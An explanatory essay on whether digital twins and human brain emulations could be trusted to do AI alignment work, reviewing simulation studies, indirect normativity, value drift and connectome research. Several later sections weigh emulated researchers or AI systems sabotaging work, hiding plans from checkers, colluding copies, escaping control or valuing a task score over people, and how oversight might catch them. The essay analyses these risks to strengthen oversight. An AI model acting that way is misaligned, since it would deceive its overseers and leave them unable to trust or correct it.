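In *Generative Agent Simulations of 1,000 People* (2024), Park, Zou and colleagues built models of 1,052 Americans. An AI interviewed each person for two hours about their life and opinions, following a script sociologists wrote for another project. The team put the whole transcript, about 6,500 words on average, into a language model's prompt and told the model to imitate that person.

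The people and their models then answered 177 questions from the General Social Survey, a long-running American survey of attitudes to subjects such as race, religion and gender roles. The models matched people's own answers 68.85 per cent of the time, compared with 27 per cent for random guessing. When people retook the survey two weeks later, they repeated only 81.25 per cent of their answers. Dividing the models' score by this figure gives the study's main result, a normalised accuracy of 0.85.

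Much of that accuracy didn't come from the interviews. Models given only a person's age, gender, race and political ideology scored 0.71. The April 2026 revision of *Generative Agent Simulations of 1,000 People* gives a smaller gap in its abstract, with 83 per cent for interviews and 74 per cent for demographic facts. Giving the models both interviews and survey answers raised the score only to 86 per cent.

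The economic games are better evidence about cooperation, because people played them for real money. In the dictator game, for example, one player divides a sum and the other has to accept the result. Across five such games, the models' choices had a normalised correlation of 0.66 with people's own. But the models' average error was not significantly smaller than that of models given only demographic facts (p = 0.89).

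The correlation looks better than the error because the team compared each person with their model across several games, rather than comparing different people within one game. If most people give more in one game than in another, a model that predicts this general pattern will correlate well with almost anyone. Two hours of someone's life story helped predict their opinions, but there is little sign that it helped predict how they would treat a stranger.

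Park and colleagues also repeated five published experiments with both the people and the models. The same four effects appeared in both, but the models' effect sizes were much less accurate. In an experiment by Oliver Schilke and colleagues on how power affects trust, the effect was 0.33 standard deviations in people and 2.97 in the models. By the formula used earlier for the friendly remark, a researcher who planned a study from the models' result would recruit two people per group, but would need about 144 per group to detect the real effect.

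Effect sizes in people and models correlated at 0.98 across five experiments, but one very large effect accounts for much of this. Without it, the correlation falls to about 0.75, and the remaining four experiments are too few to establish much.

### Digital twins

Peng, Gui and colleagues (2025) set a harder test in *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors*. Their digital twins are language models supplied with detailed information about real people, who had already answered more than 500 questions about their personality, reasoning, economic preferences and background. An earlier study of the same people had reported that twins were 88 per cent as accurate as the people's own repeated answers, but had not tested how well a model would do with less information.

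The team ran 19 new studies with 1,784 of these people and their twins, measuring 164 outcomes. They scored accuracy by subtracting the gap between the twin's answer and the person's, as a share of the scale's range, from 1. On a scale from 1 to 7, a twin that answers 6 when the person answered 5 is off by one sixth of the range, so it scores 0.833. They also measured whether people who gave higher answers than others had twins that did the same.

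| What the model knew about the person | Accuracy | Correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing (random answers, no model) | 0.629 | 0.001 |
| Nothing (language model alone) | 0.734 | 0.080 |
| 14 demographic facts | 0.746 | 0.145 |
| Answers to over 500 questions | 0.748 | 0.197 |

Once the model had the demographic facts, the 500 answers made no significant difference to its accuracy. They improved the correlation, but a correlation of 0.197 accounts for only about 4 per cent of the variation between people.

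The two measures can give different results because twins' predictions may be inaccurate but still show correctly how people compare with one another. Suppose two people with similar backgrounds rate their lack of control over their lives at 2 and 4. A model with only demographic facts might predict 3 for both. Full twins might predict 3 and 5, which are also off by one point each but in the right order.

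The twins also resembled one another too much. Their answers varied less than people's on 154 of the 164 outcomes, and on average were closer to the language model's default answer than to those of the person they were supposed to copy. The group averages were often wrong too, differing from the human average by about a third of a standard deviation. Peng and colleagues calculate that asking ten people would give a roughly equally good estimate.

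Twins did somewhat better than average on questions about conflict and helping others, which is encouraging for research on human-human alignment. They did worse on questions where one answer was more socially acceptable, and tended to give that answer. They were more likely than their human counterparts to believe that people are fair and can be trusted, and more willing to pay taxes for other people's healthcare. A researcher who used them to study conflict would probably underestimate how much there is. The twins were also more accurate for people who were richer, better educated or politically moderate.

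A more capable language model may not fix this. Peng and colleagues tried several other models, including GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro, and got their best correlation, 0.232, from the older GPT-4.1 with a different setting. They did not test the models released later in 2026. A summary about a tenth as long as the full set of answers worked about as well, so asking more questions of the same kind probably wouldn't help much either.

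### Centaur

Park and Peng's teams mostly left the language model unchanged and changed its instructions. Binz, Akata and colleagues (2025), in *A foundation model to predict and capture human cognition*, fine-tuned Meta's language model Llama 3.1 on human choices. They transcribed 160 psychology experiments, with 60,092 participants and more than ten million choices, into plain English for the training. The resulting model, Centaur, is a model of people in general, and its information about a particular participant is mostly that person's earlier choices in the same experiment.

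The team left a tenth of the participants out of the training data and used them for testing. The test scores imply that Centaur typically assigned a probability of about 64 per cent to the choice a person made, compared with 57 per cent for specialised models from cognitive science and 56 per cent for Llama before the extra training. Centaur beat the specialised models in all but one experiment.

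Centaur also predicted people's choices well when the story in one experiment from its training data was changed from spaceships looking for treasure to magic carpets. In another test, participants had to guess the next move of either a person or an artificial player in economic games. Centaur correctly predicted 64 per cent of the person's moves and 35 per cent of the artificial player's. The original human participants had shown a similar difference.

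It is debatable how new these situations were. One test used a game with three slot machines. The training data contained no games with exactly three machines, but it did contain games with two and with more than three. *Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS* (2026) argues that nobody can judge such a model's performance without examining its training data closely.

Predicting someone's next choice is also easier than behaving like them, a distinction Musslick (2025) considers crucial. Suppose a man cooperates with his partner for several rounds, betrays him for several rounds, and then cooperates again. A model that repeats the man's last move will be right most of the time. If the same model plays by itself, it will repeat its own first move forever and never switch as he did. Binz and colleagues therefore also let Centaur play alone, feeding its own choices back to it. In a game with two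 slot machines, it earned an average of 54.12 points, compared with 52.78 for people, and explored unfamiliar options about as much as they did.

Critics have found clearer failures elsewhere. Jeffrey Bowers and his colleagues tested Centaur and found that its short-term memory and reaction times differed considerably from people's, according to the University of Bristol's *Professor Jeffery Bowers Calls New AI Model of Human Mind 'Absurd'*. Neuroscience News reports that another critique found Centaur's worst weakness was in understanding the questions. Peng and colleagues built digital twins on Centaur that did worse than those built on GPT, but they suggest that the older Llama model or their own formatting may be the cause.

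### An answer and its cause

Suppose researchers make a digital twin of the club treasurer and ask it whether she would steal if she had sole control of the money and no audit. The twin says no. The real treasurer would probably say the same, so the twin has predicted her answer correctly. But the researchers wanted to know what she would do, and she has never been in that position. Her interview therefore contains no record of how she behaves in it, and the model has to rely on what other people do, or on what people generally say about themselves.

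An emulation of the club's treasurer would also face a situation it had never met, but it would respond through copies of the mechanisms she would use, such as her fear of getting caught or her affection for the club. A model trained on her behaviour only has to reproduce the results of those mechanisms in the situations it was trained on. If she has been honest under audit for twenty years, loyalty and fear explain her record equally well, so the model can reproduce it without distinguishing between them.

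A model can get a group's average right even if it varies too little. If half of a group would give a stranger 5 francs out of 10 and the other half would give 1, a model that always gives 3 matches the average but is wrong about everyone. That might not matter to a charity estimating its income, but it matters a great deal in a study of conflict, because one dishonest treasurer can steal a club's money, and models that vary too little will tend to leave out the most dishonest people.

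Editing such a model is even less informative about the brain. To repeat Knoch's experiment, a researcher could tell a language model that its right dorsolateral prefrontal cortex had been suppressed. The model might then accept more unfair offers, but perhaps only because its training data included articles about the experiment. The researcher could instead switch off parts of the model until it accepted unfair offers. This would show which parts the model uses to reject them, but no part of the model is a copy of that area of the cortex.

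Binz and colleagues found that Centaur's internal activity matched human brain activity better after training, although they had not trained it for this. This is a reason to look for similarities, but two things can vary together without doing the same job. A frightened person's heart rate and sweating both increase, but a drug that stopped the sweating would not necessarily slow the heart.

*Not Even Wrong* (2025) notes that Centaur's method means researchers don't have to design a model of the mind. This lets one model cover 160 experiments, but nobody has had to propose how the mind produces the choices, so a good score doesn't confirm any particular explanation.

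### A low-fidelity mouse

Recordings of the brain could narrow the gap, and the most concrete plans concern mice. At the 2023 workshop in Oxfordshire, one group proposed recording video and audio of a mouse's entire life. According to Foresight Institute, researchers would infer an artificial neural network that could have produced the mouse's behaviour and use it as a virtual twin. They would compare the twin with the mouse, by then two years old, on new tasks, then map the mouse's connectome to check whether the two were functionally equivalent. The group estimated that the project would cost about $10 million.

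Liu and colleagues' loneliness experiments show how a model built this way could go wrong. In an ordinary cage, a mouse with company can usually see, hear, smell and touch the other mice. A model trained on film of such cages could learn that isolated mice seek company without learning that touch is what satisfies them. It might then wrongly predict that a mouse would be content with sisters it could only hear and smell through a divider.

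Catalin Mitelut, a neuroscientist at New York University and the University of Basel, planned to add recordings of neurons to behavioural data. Rao describes Mitelut's proposal to record freely moving rodents and train a model, much like a language model, to predict both their behaviour and their brain activity. Mitelut's work also includes modelling what the animals find rewarding. In 2024, the Foresight Institute announced that it would launch a million-dollar prize for a low-fidelity mouse brain emulation.

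Patrick Mineault thinks there may already be nearly enough data to train large models of this kind, since a million hours of neural recordings correspond to about a trillion tokens, the small units of text on which language models train. But a two-year lifespan is only about 17,500 hours, so even a recording of a mouse's whole life would supply less than 2 per cent of the total, and the model would have to learn mostly from other animals. Researchers are finding ways to match up neurons from different brains, which makes it possible to combine their recordings. The resulting model might be good at representing mice in general but, like digital twins, tend to make individuals too alike.

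In 2025, a team led by the neuroscientist Andreas Tolias published a model trained on recordings from the visual cortex of mice watching films. It predicted how neurons would respond to kinds of images absent from its training data. This is better evidence of generalisation than a correct survey answer, because the model had to predict the activity of individual cells. But a model of the visual cortex leaves out the deep structures where Byrnes would look for social drives.

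Aurelia Song of the brain-preservation company Nectome has suggested training a model only on functional MRI scans of human brains, the way others train models on video. These scans are too coarse to separate the small cell groups that Byrnes wants to study, so nobody could edit an individual group in the resulting model.

Experimenters can also make a model trained on brain recordings more trustworthy by interfering with the brain while they record it. The Berkeley group on low-fidelity emulation listed such interventions among its measures of success. Liu's mice would make a good test. Researchers could train a model on undisturbed animals, then use it to predict what a mouse with companions will do when they switch on its isolation neurons. If the model correctly predicted that the mouse would seek more contact, and also predicted the effects of other interventions, they would have some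 reason to trust an edit to the same part of the model.

### What to ask them

Language models that imitate people are most useful where a wrong answer is easy to discover. A mediator could try two hundred versions of the brother's remark on models of many different siblings, pick the five that most often rescued the talks, and test those on real families. Researchers might also use the models to find a confusing question before paying a thousand people to answer it. The models can suggest how broad groups differ in what they say they value, if someone checks the results against a sample of real people. Park and colleagues wrote in Stanford HAI's *Simulating Human Behavior with AI Agents* that current designs must "cover some distance" before their use is reliable.

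Researchers could learn more from models trained on neural recordings than from models trained on behaviour alone. For example, if experimenters had recorded a brain region and interfered with it, a model might show whether a signal from that region changes how a mouse treats its companions. Researchers could therefore use these models to answer some questions about social drives before anyone builds a high-fidelity emulation.

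Other questions depend on the mechanism inside a particular person's brain. These include whether compassion and spite share a circuit, whether a year of power changes what someone cares about, and whether a treasurer is loyal or just afraid of the audit. A digital twin is a particularly poor way to answer the last question, because a treasurer who meant to steal would try to give an interviewer the same answers as an honest one.

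## Could emulated people be trusted to work on alignment themselves?

Some advocates of emulation would employ emulated people as alignment researchers without being sure they could be trusted, on the grounds that most people are honest enough and oversight would catch some of the rest. Nobody knows how to make a newly designed AI system care about people, but a faithful copy of a decent person would care about them from the start.

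At the 2024 workshop in Berkeley, the group planning a new emulation roadmap thought emulation could produce entities that are "aligned by default" and have superhuman abilities. Rao also reproduces a table in which participants listed "solves alignment" as a benefit of high-fidelity emulation, reasoning that accurate enough copies of humans would be aligned with humans. But people are not reliably aligned with one another, so perfect copies of them wouldn't be either. A more defensible claim is that emulated researchers would be about as trustworthy as their originals and could get much more done.

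### What a fast team could do

Daniel Eth argued in 2017 that AGI would be less dangerous if emulated people created it than if biological people did, partly because emulated people could think faster. In *The Age of Em*, the economist Robin Hanson tries to predict how a society of emulated workers would function. He expects the cost of running an emulated worker to be roughly proportional to its speed over a wide range. If so, an employer could run one researcher at a hundred times normal speed for about the price of running a hundred at normal speed. Ten of these fast researchers would do a thousand years of work in a calendar year.

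Even if emulated researchers thought 100 times faster, some of their work would not speed up. Suppose a fifth of an alignment project's time is spent waiting for experiments that take as long as before. The project would take 0.2 + 0.8/100, or about 0.21, of its original time, so the team would finish about five times faster. Emulated researchers would help most with problems that mainly need thought, such as mathematical proofs.

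Emulated people might also make good supervisors of AI systems. Nobody can check every step of a system that takes a thousand steps a minute, but to an emulated person running a hundred times faster than normal, it would seem to take only ten steps a minute.

### A goal defined by a person's conclusions

Emulated researchers who meant well would still have to give an AI system a goal. In *A formalization of indirect normativity*, Christiano (2012) suggested defining the goal as whatever a particular person would conclude after thinking about it for a very long time. The EA Forum's *Indirect normativity* explains the general idea of specifying an AI system's values by reference to what someone would value under ideal conditions, instead of listing them.

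The definition has to be exact enough for a machine to use. First, choose a person and record her brain in detail. The recordings pick out a mathematical model of her, h, for instance the simplest program that fits them. Then describe a virtual environment, E, in which she has an extremely powerful computer and as much time as she needs. Finally, specify how she reports her conclusion, which is a score for every way the world might go. The AI system's goal is to make this score, U, as high as possible:

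U = the scores that h settles on in E

An AI system could reason about U without anyone running the model. *Thoughts on the Value-Loading Problem* (2023) compares U to the number of primes below 2 to the power 2¹⁰⁰. That number is simple to define, and although nobody could ever count the primes, mathematicians have a formula that gives a close estimate. Similarly, an AI system might be confident that the woman would not want everyone to die long before it could work out her views on anything subtle.

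This would be one way to handle the smoker who resolves on Sunday to quit and smokes on Monday. The researchers wouldn't have to decide which day showed his real values, because the model of him would decide after long reflection. They would still need the normative assumption that what the model concludes in this particular environment is what he wants.

Christiano did not consider the proposal an adequate solution. He claimed only that it was the first precise goal to be "not terrible", meaning it wouldn't obviously lead to disaster if an AI system pursued it without restrictions.

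One difficulty is isolation. A woman who spends a thousand years alone with a computer may go mad, or come to hold views that she would have dropped after one conversation with a friend. The designers could give her company, but then they would have to choose the company. They would also have to choose what her body is like. *Thoughts on the Value-Loading Problem* reports that its author thinks best on a walk or lying face down on a couch, and is less charitable when hungry. That is a reason to leave hunger out of the model, but people who have never been hungry may find it harder to sympathise with those who are. Each of these choices could change the conclusion she reaches, so the designers would be making ethical decisions even when they seemed to be settling technical details.

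Long runs also give errors time to build up. Digital error correction can easily prevent some of them, and Forethought's *AGI and Lock-in* argues that it could keep stored values intact for millions of years. But error correction only protects the model from accidental changes. If the model starts out slightly more suspicious than the real woman, error correction will preserve the extra suspicion too.

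She could also make a mistake. If each year of reflection carried a one in a thousand chance of an error that she never corrected, the chance of at least one such error in a thousand years would be about 63 per cent. She could reduce the risk by saving copies of herself and accepting only conclusions that several of them reached separately. This would catch slips by individual copies, but not a fault that they all shared.

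Even a small error in U could be serious if a powerful AI system maximised U. *Thoughts on the Value-Loading Problem* appeals to Goodhart's law, which holds that a good measure often stops being one when people make it their target. Exam marks, for example, track learning less well once a school teaches only for the exam. Similarly, a score that ranks ordinary situations sensibly may be highest in some strange world that the real woman would hate.

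The result may also depend heavily on who is chosen. If all reasonable people would eventually reach the same conclusion, almost anyone could be chosen. *Thoughts on the Value-Loading Problem* takes this possibility seriously but considers it too uncertain to bet the future on. It prefers Yudkowsky's proposal, coherent extrapolated volition, which would draw on what humanity as a whole would want if people knew more and had thought longer. That would be fairer, but somebody would have to decide how to combine the conclusions of people who still disagreed.

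Christiano later had other misgivings about his definition. He wasn't sure that an AI system could reason about anything so abstract, and he worried that people in such an unfamiliar situation might reach bad conclusions. His later version refers to people living in the real world, whom an AI system protects while they work out what they want.

### How much would a copy care about its original?

An emulated researcher would actually run, so her employers would depend on how she behaves as well as on what she concludes. Cole Wyeth, an AI safety researcher, thinks emulation shows that a more capable agent can be aligned with a less capable one. In *Alignment as uploading with more steps* (2025), he imagines a faster copy of himself and expects the two would look after each other.

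Wyeth distinguishes weak upload sufficiency from strong upload sufficiency. The weak claim is that a typical emulation cares "at least a little bit" about its original, so that if it became all-powerful, it would protect that person, including from its own successors. The strong claim is that near-perfect alignment is possible, even to the point where the emulation acts only on what the original wanted before the scan. Wyeth is confident that the weak claim holds for any competently run emulation. He thinks the strong claim is approximately true of some people but not of everyone.

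His evidence is mainly introspection, which he has not been able to test on an actual copy of himself. He accepts that bad treatment could turn an emulation against its original. One that had to work constantly for no reward might try to escape and take over the original's life, and almost anyone would give way under torture.

The weak claim could be true of someone who would still be unsafe as an alignment researcher. Suppose an emulated woman has to design an AI system that will enforce the law, and the law gives emulated people no rights. She may be very fond of the person she was copied from and still build in a loophole for herself and her friends. To trust her, her employers would need to know that something closer to the strong claim was true of her in particular.

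Both claims are also about one emulation and one original, so even if the strong one is true, the emulation could still harm other people. A reader of Wyeth's essay described meeting a charming chief executive who seemed to place no moral value on other people. A copy of that man might serve him perfectly and endanger everyone else. Wyeth replied that he would emulate more than ten people, and eventually perhaps everyone, so that the decent majority could band together and enforce norms as people do now. This seems a reasonable answer if power stays spread out, but it is weaker if the chief executive is emulated first or can buy enough computers to outnumber the others with copies of himself.

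Careful selection of the first few people to emulate would help, and Wyeth suggests choosing people who are good at philosophy. Another reader objected that philosophers are disproportionately atheists, so many people would not accept the group as representing them. This may not matter much for a research team with limited authority, but it would matter a great deal if the team went on to decide what a powerful AI system should value.

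### A century of work in a year

Speed makes emulated researchers useful, but it also gives them more time to change. A team that runs at a hundred times normal speed for a year lives through a century, so by the end of the year its members would be a hundred years older in experience than the people their employers vetted. Wyeth expects value drift, a gradual change in what an agent cares about, to turn strong upload sufficiency into the weak kind over time, or perhaps something worse. An emulation that wanted to serve its original's goals would have to keep studying the original to remember what they were.

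He isn't very worried about value drift in general, because people usually approve of how their values have changed. One of his readers pointed out that this is close to a tautology, since the person who approves already has the new values. The reader could imagine becoming, after several hundred years, someone who would horrify his present self. The reader has the stronger argument when an employer is deciding whether to trust a research team. The employer trusted the researchers as they were before their values changed, so their later approval of the changes is little evidence that they can still be trusted.

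The emulated researchers would soon talk mostly to one another, because outsiders would seem so slow. They might also gain power over people who could no longer follow what they were doing. Short laboratory games provide very little evidence about how a century of this would affect them.

One remedy for value drift is to restore each researcher regularly to a saved state from before the project began. If her employers did this after every month of her subjective time, her values could never drift for longer than a month. But she would forget everything she had discovered and have to relearn it from notes. If reading the notes took two weeks, she would have only two weeks left to add to them. An earlier version of her whose values had drifted could also use the notes to persuade her.

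A gentler version would use the saved state only for comparison, as in the experiment with the treasurer. If the researcher and her earlier self answered a dilemma differently, her employers would have to judge whether she had become wiser or more corrupt. A researcher who has learned that a safety method doesn't work, for example, should change her answer. Unless she had also become much better at lying, she could explain the change to her earlier self, who could say whether the explanation was convincing.

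### Copies that like being copied

Values can also change across a population even if no individual changes. Rao summarises a talk in which Maria Avramidou of the University of Oxford considered emulations as subjects of natural selection. She argued that successful emulations would begin with human values, so nobody would need to specify them. The values that later became common would depend on which emulations did well in their environment.

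An example with invented numbers shows how fast this could happen. A team has 100 emulated researchers. Ninety-nine are reluctant to copy themselves, so their group grows by only 10 per cent a year. The other one enjoys being copied, as do her copies, so their group doubles every year. After eight years, the reluctant group has about 212 members and the keen group has 256. The keen group is now the majority, although nobody has changed her mind. If the emulations ran at a hundred times normal speed, those eight years would take about a month of real time.

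Employers could prevent this by controlling the copying themselves, but then they would choose whom to copy. A manager who needs more researchers will probably copy the most productive, and might prefer the ones who never complain or ask what the work is for. Hanson expects competition to fill his imagined economy with copies of a few unusually productive people. Copies of one person would form a clan, whose members know and trust one another much better than they do outsiders.

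Carl Shulman argued in a 2010 paper that selection would favour "superorganisms", groups of related emulations whose members would sacrifice themselves for the group's aims. For example, if a copy is willing to be deleted when her task is done, the group can give her computing power to someone more useful. Such a group could also keep secrets and stick to agreements that ordinary people would break.

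Whether that is good depends on the group's aims. Shulman thought superorganisms might help solve global coordination problems, but might also be better able to override human values. A clan of honest alignment researchers would be hard to bribe. But if the clan came to think outsiders were about to ruin its work, it might have no member willing to warn them.

Rao reports that Avramidou was fairly hopeful, because people can shape the emulations' environment and incentives, for instance by giving more computing time to those that cooperate with biological people. This works only while whoever sets the incentives faces no serious competition. One of Wyeth's readers imagined two organisations, one that used only faithful copies of people and another that freely altered its emulations, giving them much larger working memories and the power to split and merge. The second would probably outcompete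 the first unless something stopped it. Wyeth suggests that regulators could ban reckless alterations, or that most of the resources could go to organisations with reasonable standards. He also trusts the emulations to work out a solution, but this assumes that they have stayed trustworthy.

### Intelligence without the drives

All of these arguments depend on a faithful copy, which the first usable emulations may not be. The argument that emulated people would be safe requires them to have everything that makes people care for one another. If Byrnes is right, much of that depends on the hypothalamus and brainstem. The cortex is more uniform than these regions, so modelling one patch of it well would take engineers some way towards modelling the rest.

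The cortex's work is also easier to test. It is easy to see that an emulation can't prove a theorem, but hard to tell whether it feels guilty at the right moments and by the right amount. A company that wanted a researcher would notice faulty reasoning immediately but might never check for faulty guilt. It could end up with a copy that solved problems as well as the original but had lost most of the original's concern for others.

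Such a copy might still seem warm. An adult's cortex contains decades of learning about kindness, so the copy could describe it, recognise it and probably imitate it. But without the drives, nothing would keep kindness rewarding. The engineers would have to supply some other signal to keep the emulation working, perhaps a score for finished tasks, and the emulation might slowly learn to care about the score instead. Participants in Berkeley noted a similar risk for AI systems modelled on human social abilities. Rao's list of dangers includes understanding other people's feelings without any tendency to share them.

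Engineers will be tempted to fill such gaps with machine learning. If a scan doesn't show how a group of cells responds to a hormone, they can train a neural network on recordings until the emulation behaves like the person. The network will be most accurate in the situations that are most common in the recordings. Suppose one recorded moment in 10,000 involves a serious temptation to betray someone. A network could get all of those moments wrong and still be right 99.99 per cent of the time. The argument that the emulation has human values because it has a human brain gets weaker as engineers replace more of the brain in this way.

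Wyeth's own plan relies almost entirely on learning. He would train a system to predict a person's actions using detailed brain recordings. Because the system could read off a decision the person had already made, he would supply older and older recordings as training went on. This would force the system to predict the decision itself.

Wyeth also discusses an objection from Yudkowsky, who compares such a system to an alien actress playing a human. Predicting a person well is harder than behaving like them, because it requires judging how likely they are to do each of many things, rather than just doing one thing they might do. Training might therefore produce something cleverer than the person, which calculates what they would do and has aims of its own. Wyeth accepts the argument but thinks the brain recordings would make prediction much easier, so that simulating the person becomes the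 best strategy. He warns strongly against starting from a large existing AI model, because a system trained from scratch probably wouldn't end up much smarter than the person if the training went wrong.

The Berkeley group on high-fidelity emulation judged its approach safer than low-fidelity emulation, but thought that combining the two could help. In comparing them, Rao mentions using a learned model to make a high-fidelity emulation match recorded brain activity and behaviour again. This seems a better use of machine learning than filling gaps, because researchers could see where the emulation and the recordings differed before deciding what to change.

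### Bostrom's two safeguards

In *Superintelligence* (2014), Nick Bostrom, who co-wrote the 2008 roadmap, describes emulation modulation as one of two ways to keep emulations safe. It means adjusting their motives directly, with the digital equivalent of psychoactive drugs. Doctors can already influence people's motives a little with drugs. In software, operators could apply the effect to selected cells, measure it and undo it. If an emulated researcher became hostile after what felt to her like fifty years, they might restore her earlier goodwill without erasing her work.

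This assumes that someone knows how each adjustment would change a person's values. A drug that makes people more trusting might make a researcher kinder, but also less likely to notice that an AI system was deceiving her. Hanson expects brains to remain so poorly understood that only a limited set of tweaks would be useful. Removing a researcher's ambition without affecting her curiosity might require most of the knowledge about human values that she was meant to help discover.

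Whoever administers the drugs also has to be trustworthy. A tiny change might turn a pacifist into someone who would approve a war, so an untrustworthy administrator could use the safeguard to take over the whole team. Some adjustments may also be wrong in themselves, even if they work.

Bostrom's second safeguard is institution design. An institution's motives depend on its members and how they are organised, so a well-designed group could be safer than any one member. In his example, the group begins with emulations whose motives people already accept. When they want to make themselves more intelligent, they first try the change on a few copies, and the others test those copies for signs of corruption. The less capable members keep control over the more capable ones, and each step is small enough for the less capable members to understand what they are checking.

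The checkers must be able to recognise corruption, and they must not all make the same mistakes. If each of ten checkers has a 30 per cent chance of missing a dangerous change, and their mistakes are independent, all ten will miss it about six times in a million. If they are ten copies of one woman and share her blind spots, all ten will miss it 30 per cent of the time. Copies of the same person might also cover up for one another, so the checkers should be copies of different people, preferably people who don't like one another much.

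*The Age of Em* suggests that emulations could read the surface of each other's minds by putting matching brain areas into matching states. Human auditors can't do this, and a researcher who was planning sabotage would find it hard to hide her plan from emulated checkers who could. But the method would presumably work best between similar brains, so a copy of the researcher might read her most accurately and also be the most likely to sympathise with her plan.

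Biological people could keep the final say, with the power to pause the team and restore its saved states. If these people reviewed the team's work once a week, a team running at a hundred times normal speed would experience nearly two years between reviews. They could slow the team down so that it did less work between reviews, but they would lose some of the speed they wanted it for.

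## Could a human emulation arrive in time to help?

A human emulation can help with alignment only if someone builds it before developers build the AI systems it was meant to make safer. Nobody has yet produced an accepted emulation of any animal. The animals researchers have studied most closely for this purpose range from a worm with about 300 neurons to a mouse with 70 million, while a human brain has 86 billion.

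### Worms, fish and flies

The nematode *Caenorhabditis elegans* is a millimetre long and has 302 neurons. Biologists published its connectome in 1986, after fifteen years of tracing cells by hand on printed micrographs. Forty years later, the worm still has no accepted emulation, as critics of the field often point out.

This is partly because the worm's wiring doesn't reliably predict how signals travel between its neurons. Zanichelli and colleagues describe an experiment that measured how activity spread between 23,433 pairs of neurons. The results often differed from predictions based on the wiring map, because the neurons also release chemicals outside their synapses. Max Schons, in *Building Brains on a Computer* (2026), adds that a crawling worm's head moves nearly twice its own width every second, which makes its cells hard to follow. The best recordings cover about half of them.

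Early projects such as OpenWorm and David Dalrymple's Nemaload began around 2011, before even these recordings existed. The most advanced model today is probably BAAIWorm, from 2024. It simulates 136 neurons in a realistic body and crawls towards food in the right zigzag pattern, but it can't learn. Another team trained neural networks on recordings from 284 worms, without modelling the biology. The networks could predict about 20 time steps ahead. By the team's scaling trend, predicting 180 steps, or roughly two minutes, would take recordings from about 8,400 worms.

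A zebrafish larva has about 100,000 neurons and is transparent, so researchers can observe activity in nearly its whole brain under a microscope. Researchers from Harvard, Janelia and Google recorded more than 70,000 neurons in one larva about once a second for two hours, then scanned the same brain with an electron microscope. Schons expected the finished connectome in 2026. The project has cost more than $10 million since 2019 and should show how one animal's wiring relates to its brain activity. The fish is less useful for studying social motives, because researchers usually record larvae at five or six days old and larvae don't start shoaling until nine or ten days.

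The adult fruit fly's brain has about 140,000 neurons, and its connectome, the map of their connections, is complete. In 2024, Philip Shiu and his colleagues turned this map into a running model in which each neuron adds up its inputs and fires when the total is high enough. They fitted only one number, the strength of a single synapse, and used it for the whole brain. When they switched on the cells that taste sugar, activity spread to the neurons that control feeding. The model agreed with experiments on 91 per cent of 164 predictions. This is good evidence that a map alone can explain some simple reflexes, but the model has no activity until someone stimulates it, and it leaves out learning and most of the chemistry that changes a fly's mood.

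### Eon Systems and the "uploaded" fly

In March 2026, a co-founder of the start-up Eon Systems posted a video of a virtual fly that walked towards food, stopped to clean dust off itself, and ate. The Decoder's *Startup claims first full brain emulation of a fruit fly* reported the company's claim that it had connected a complete brain emulation, with more than 125,000 neurons, to a simulated body. According to Carboncopies, a foundation that promotes emulation research, Eon's chief executive Michael Andregg then seemed to confirm that the company had uploaded a fly. The claim drew millions of views.

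Eon Systems' technical account, *How the Eon Team Produced a Virtual Embodied Fly* (2026), was more modest. It explains that the team, which includes Shiu, joined his brain model to existing models of fly vision and a fly's body. Every 15 milliseconds, the program passes taste and touch from the virtual world to the brain model, reads a few neurons that carry commands to the body, and moves the body accordingly. A real fly has more than a thousand of these command neurons. The walking comes from a controller that engineers trained to imitate flies, and the team chose by hand how strongly each command affects it. The vision model runs but hardly influences what the fly does.

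These details made some neuroscientists angrier, and *No, we haven't uploaded a fly yet* reports that some accused Eon of misleading conduct and gross misrepresentation. Carboncopies responded by calling for careful definitions and agreed tests of success. Andregg himself told Mindplex, in *So has a fruit fly been uploaded?*, that Eon could not trace the motor neurons, because the map came from a fly whose body nobody had scanned.

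The critics are right that this is not an upload, because much of this fly's movement comes from a controller that isn't modeled on anything inside a real fly. But Eon showed that a model built from a connectome can run in a loop with a body, which will help researchers test later models.

The virtual fly also has almost no internal state, which limits its use for studying values. A hungry fly responds to sugar differently from a full one, and isolation can make flies more aggressive. Eon's fly can't get hungry or be affected by isolation, so it can't show how either condition changes the way a fly treats others.

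### A cubic millimetre of cortex

The most detailed maps of mammalian brains cover only fragments. The MICrONS consortium has mapped a cubic millimetre of a mouse's visual cortex, with about 120,000 neurons and 523 million synapses. It had also recorded the activity of about 75,000 neurons while the mouse was alive. Software did most of the tracing, but it sometimes breaks one neuron into pieces or joins two together, and people have to correct the errors. Correcting a single mouse neuron can take 40 hours or more. By January 2025, the consortium had checked about 1,700 axons, the long fibres that carry a neuron's output.

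Another team has scanned a cubic millimetre of human temporal cortex, less than a millionth of a brain. The sample contains about 16,000 identified cells, and people have fully checked 104 neurons, spending more than three and a half hours on each. *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition* calculates that at this rate, checking a whole human brain would take about 300 billion hours, or a year's work for 150 million people.

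The images of this fragment take up 1.4 petabytes. A human brain has a volume of about 1.2 million cubic millimetres, so images of all of it would need about

1.4 × 10¹⁵ bytes × 1.2 × 10⁶ ≈ 1.7 × 10²¹ bytes

That is 1.7 zettabytes, enough to fill 1.7 billion one-terabyte drives. Zanichelli and colleagues estimate 2 to 2.8 zettabytes. The best compression software can shrink such images up to 128 times without spoiling the tracing, which would cut the 1.7 billion drives to about 13 million. The finished map would be far smaller, perhaps a few petabytes. Storage would be a large expense, but other parts of the work look harder.

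### Scanning, translation and recordings

One of today's best electron microscopes would need about 190,000 years to image a human brain. Expansion microscopy may be quicker. It uses a gel to swell the tissue until a light microscope can make out the synapses, and it lets researchers label receptors and other proteins that electron microscopes miss. *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition* estimates that 16,000 of these light microscopes could scan a brain in a year, with one or two thousand people preparing the tissue. This assumes that engineers can combine the resolution of one existing system with the speed of another. Scanning also destroys the brain, so researchers who later need to label another protein would have to use a different brain.

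Structure-to-function translation is harder to plan, because nobody knows how much data it needs. Physiologists have good equations for how a neuron responds to its inputs over the next second, but they know much less about how experience changes a neuron over hours and days. To find out, they would have to watch the same synapses for that long in a living brain, but the methods that show synapses in enough detail work only on dead tissue. One alternative is to grow neurons in dishes, stimulate them and then measure their chemical state. A million of these measurements might cost $100 million, and 100 million measurements might cost $5–10 billion.

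Most existing models avoid the problem by keeping their synapses fixed. *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition* compares an emulation with slightly wrong learning rules to a person who has taken a drug for a long time. Both would still be recognisable, but their emotions and personality would be altered. This would ruin the experiment in which copies of a club treasurer spend a year in charge of the money. If a copy started to steal, the researchers couldn't tell whether power or the faulty learning rules had changed her.

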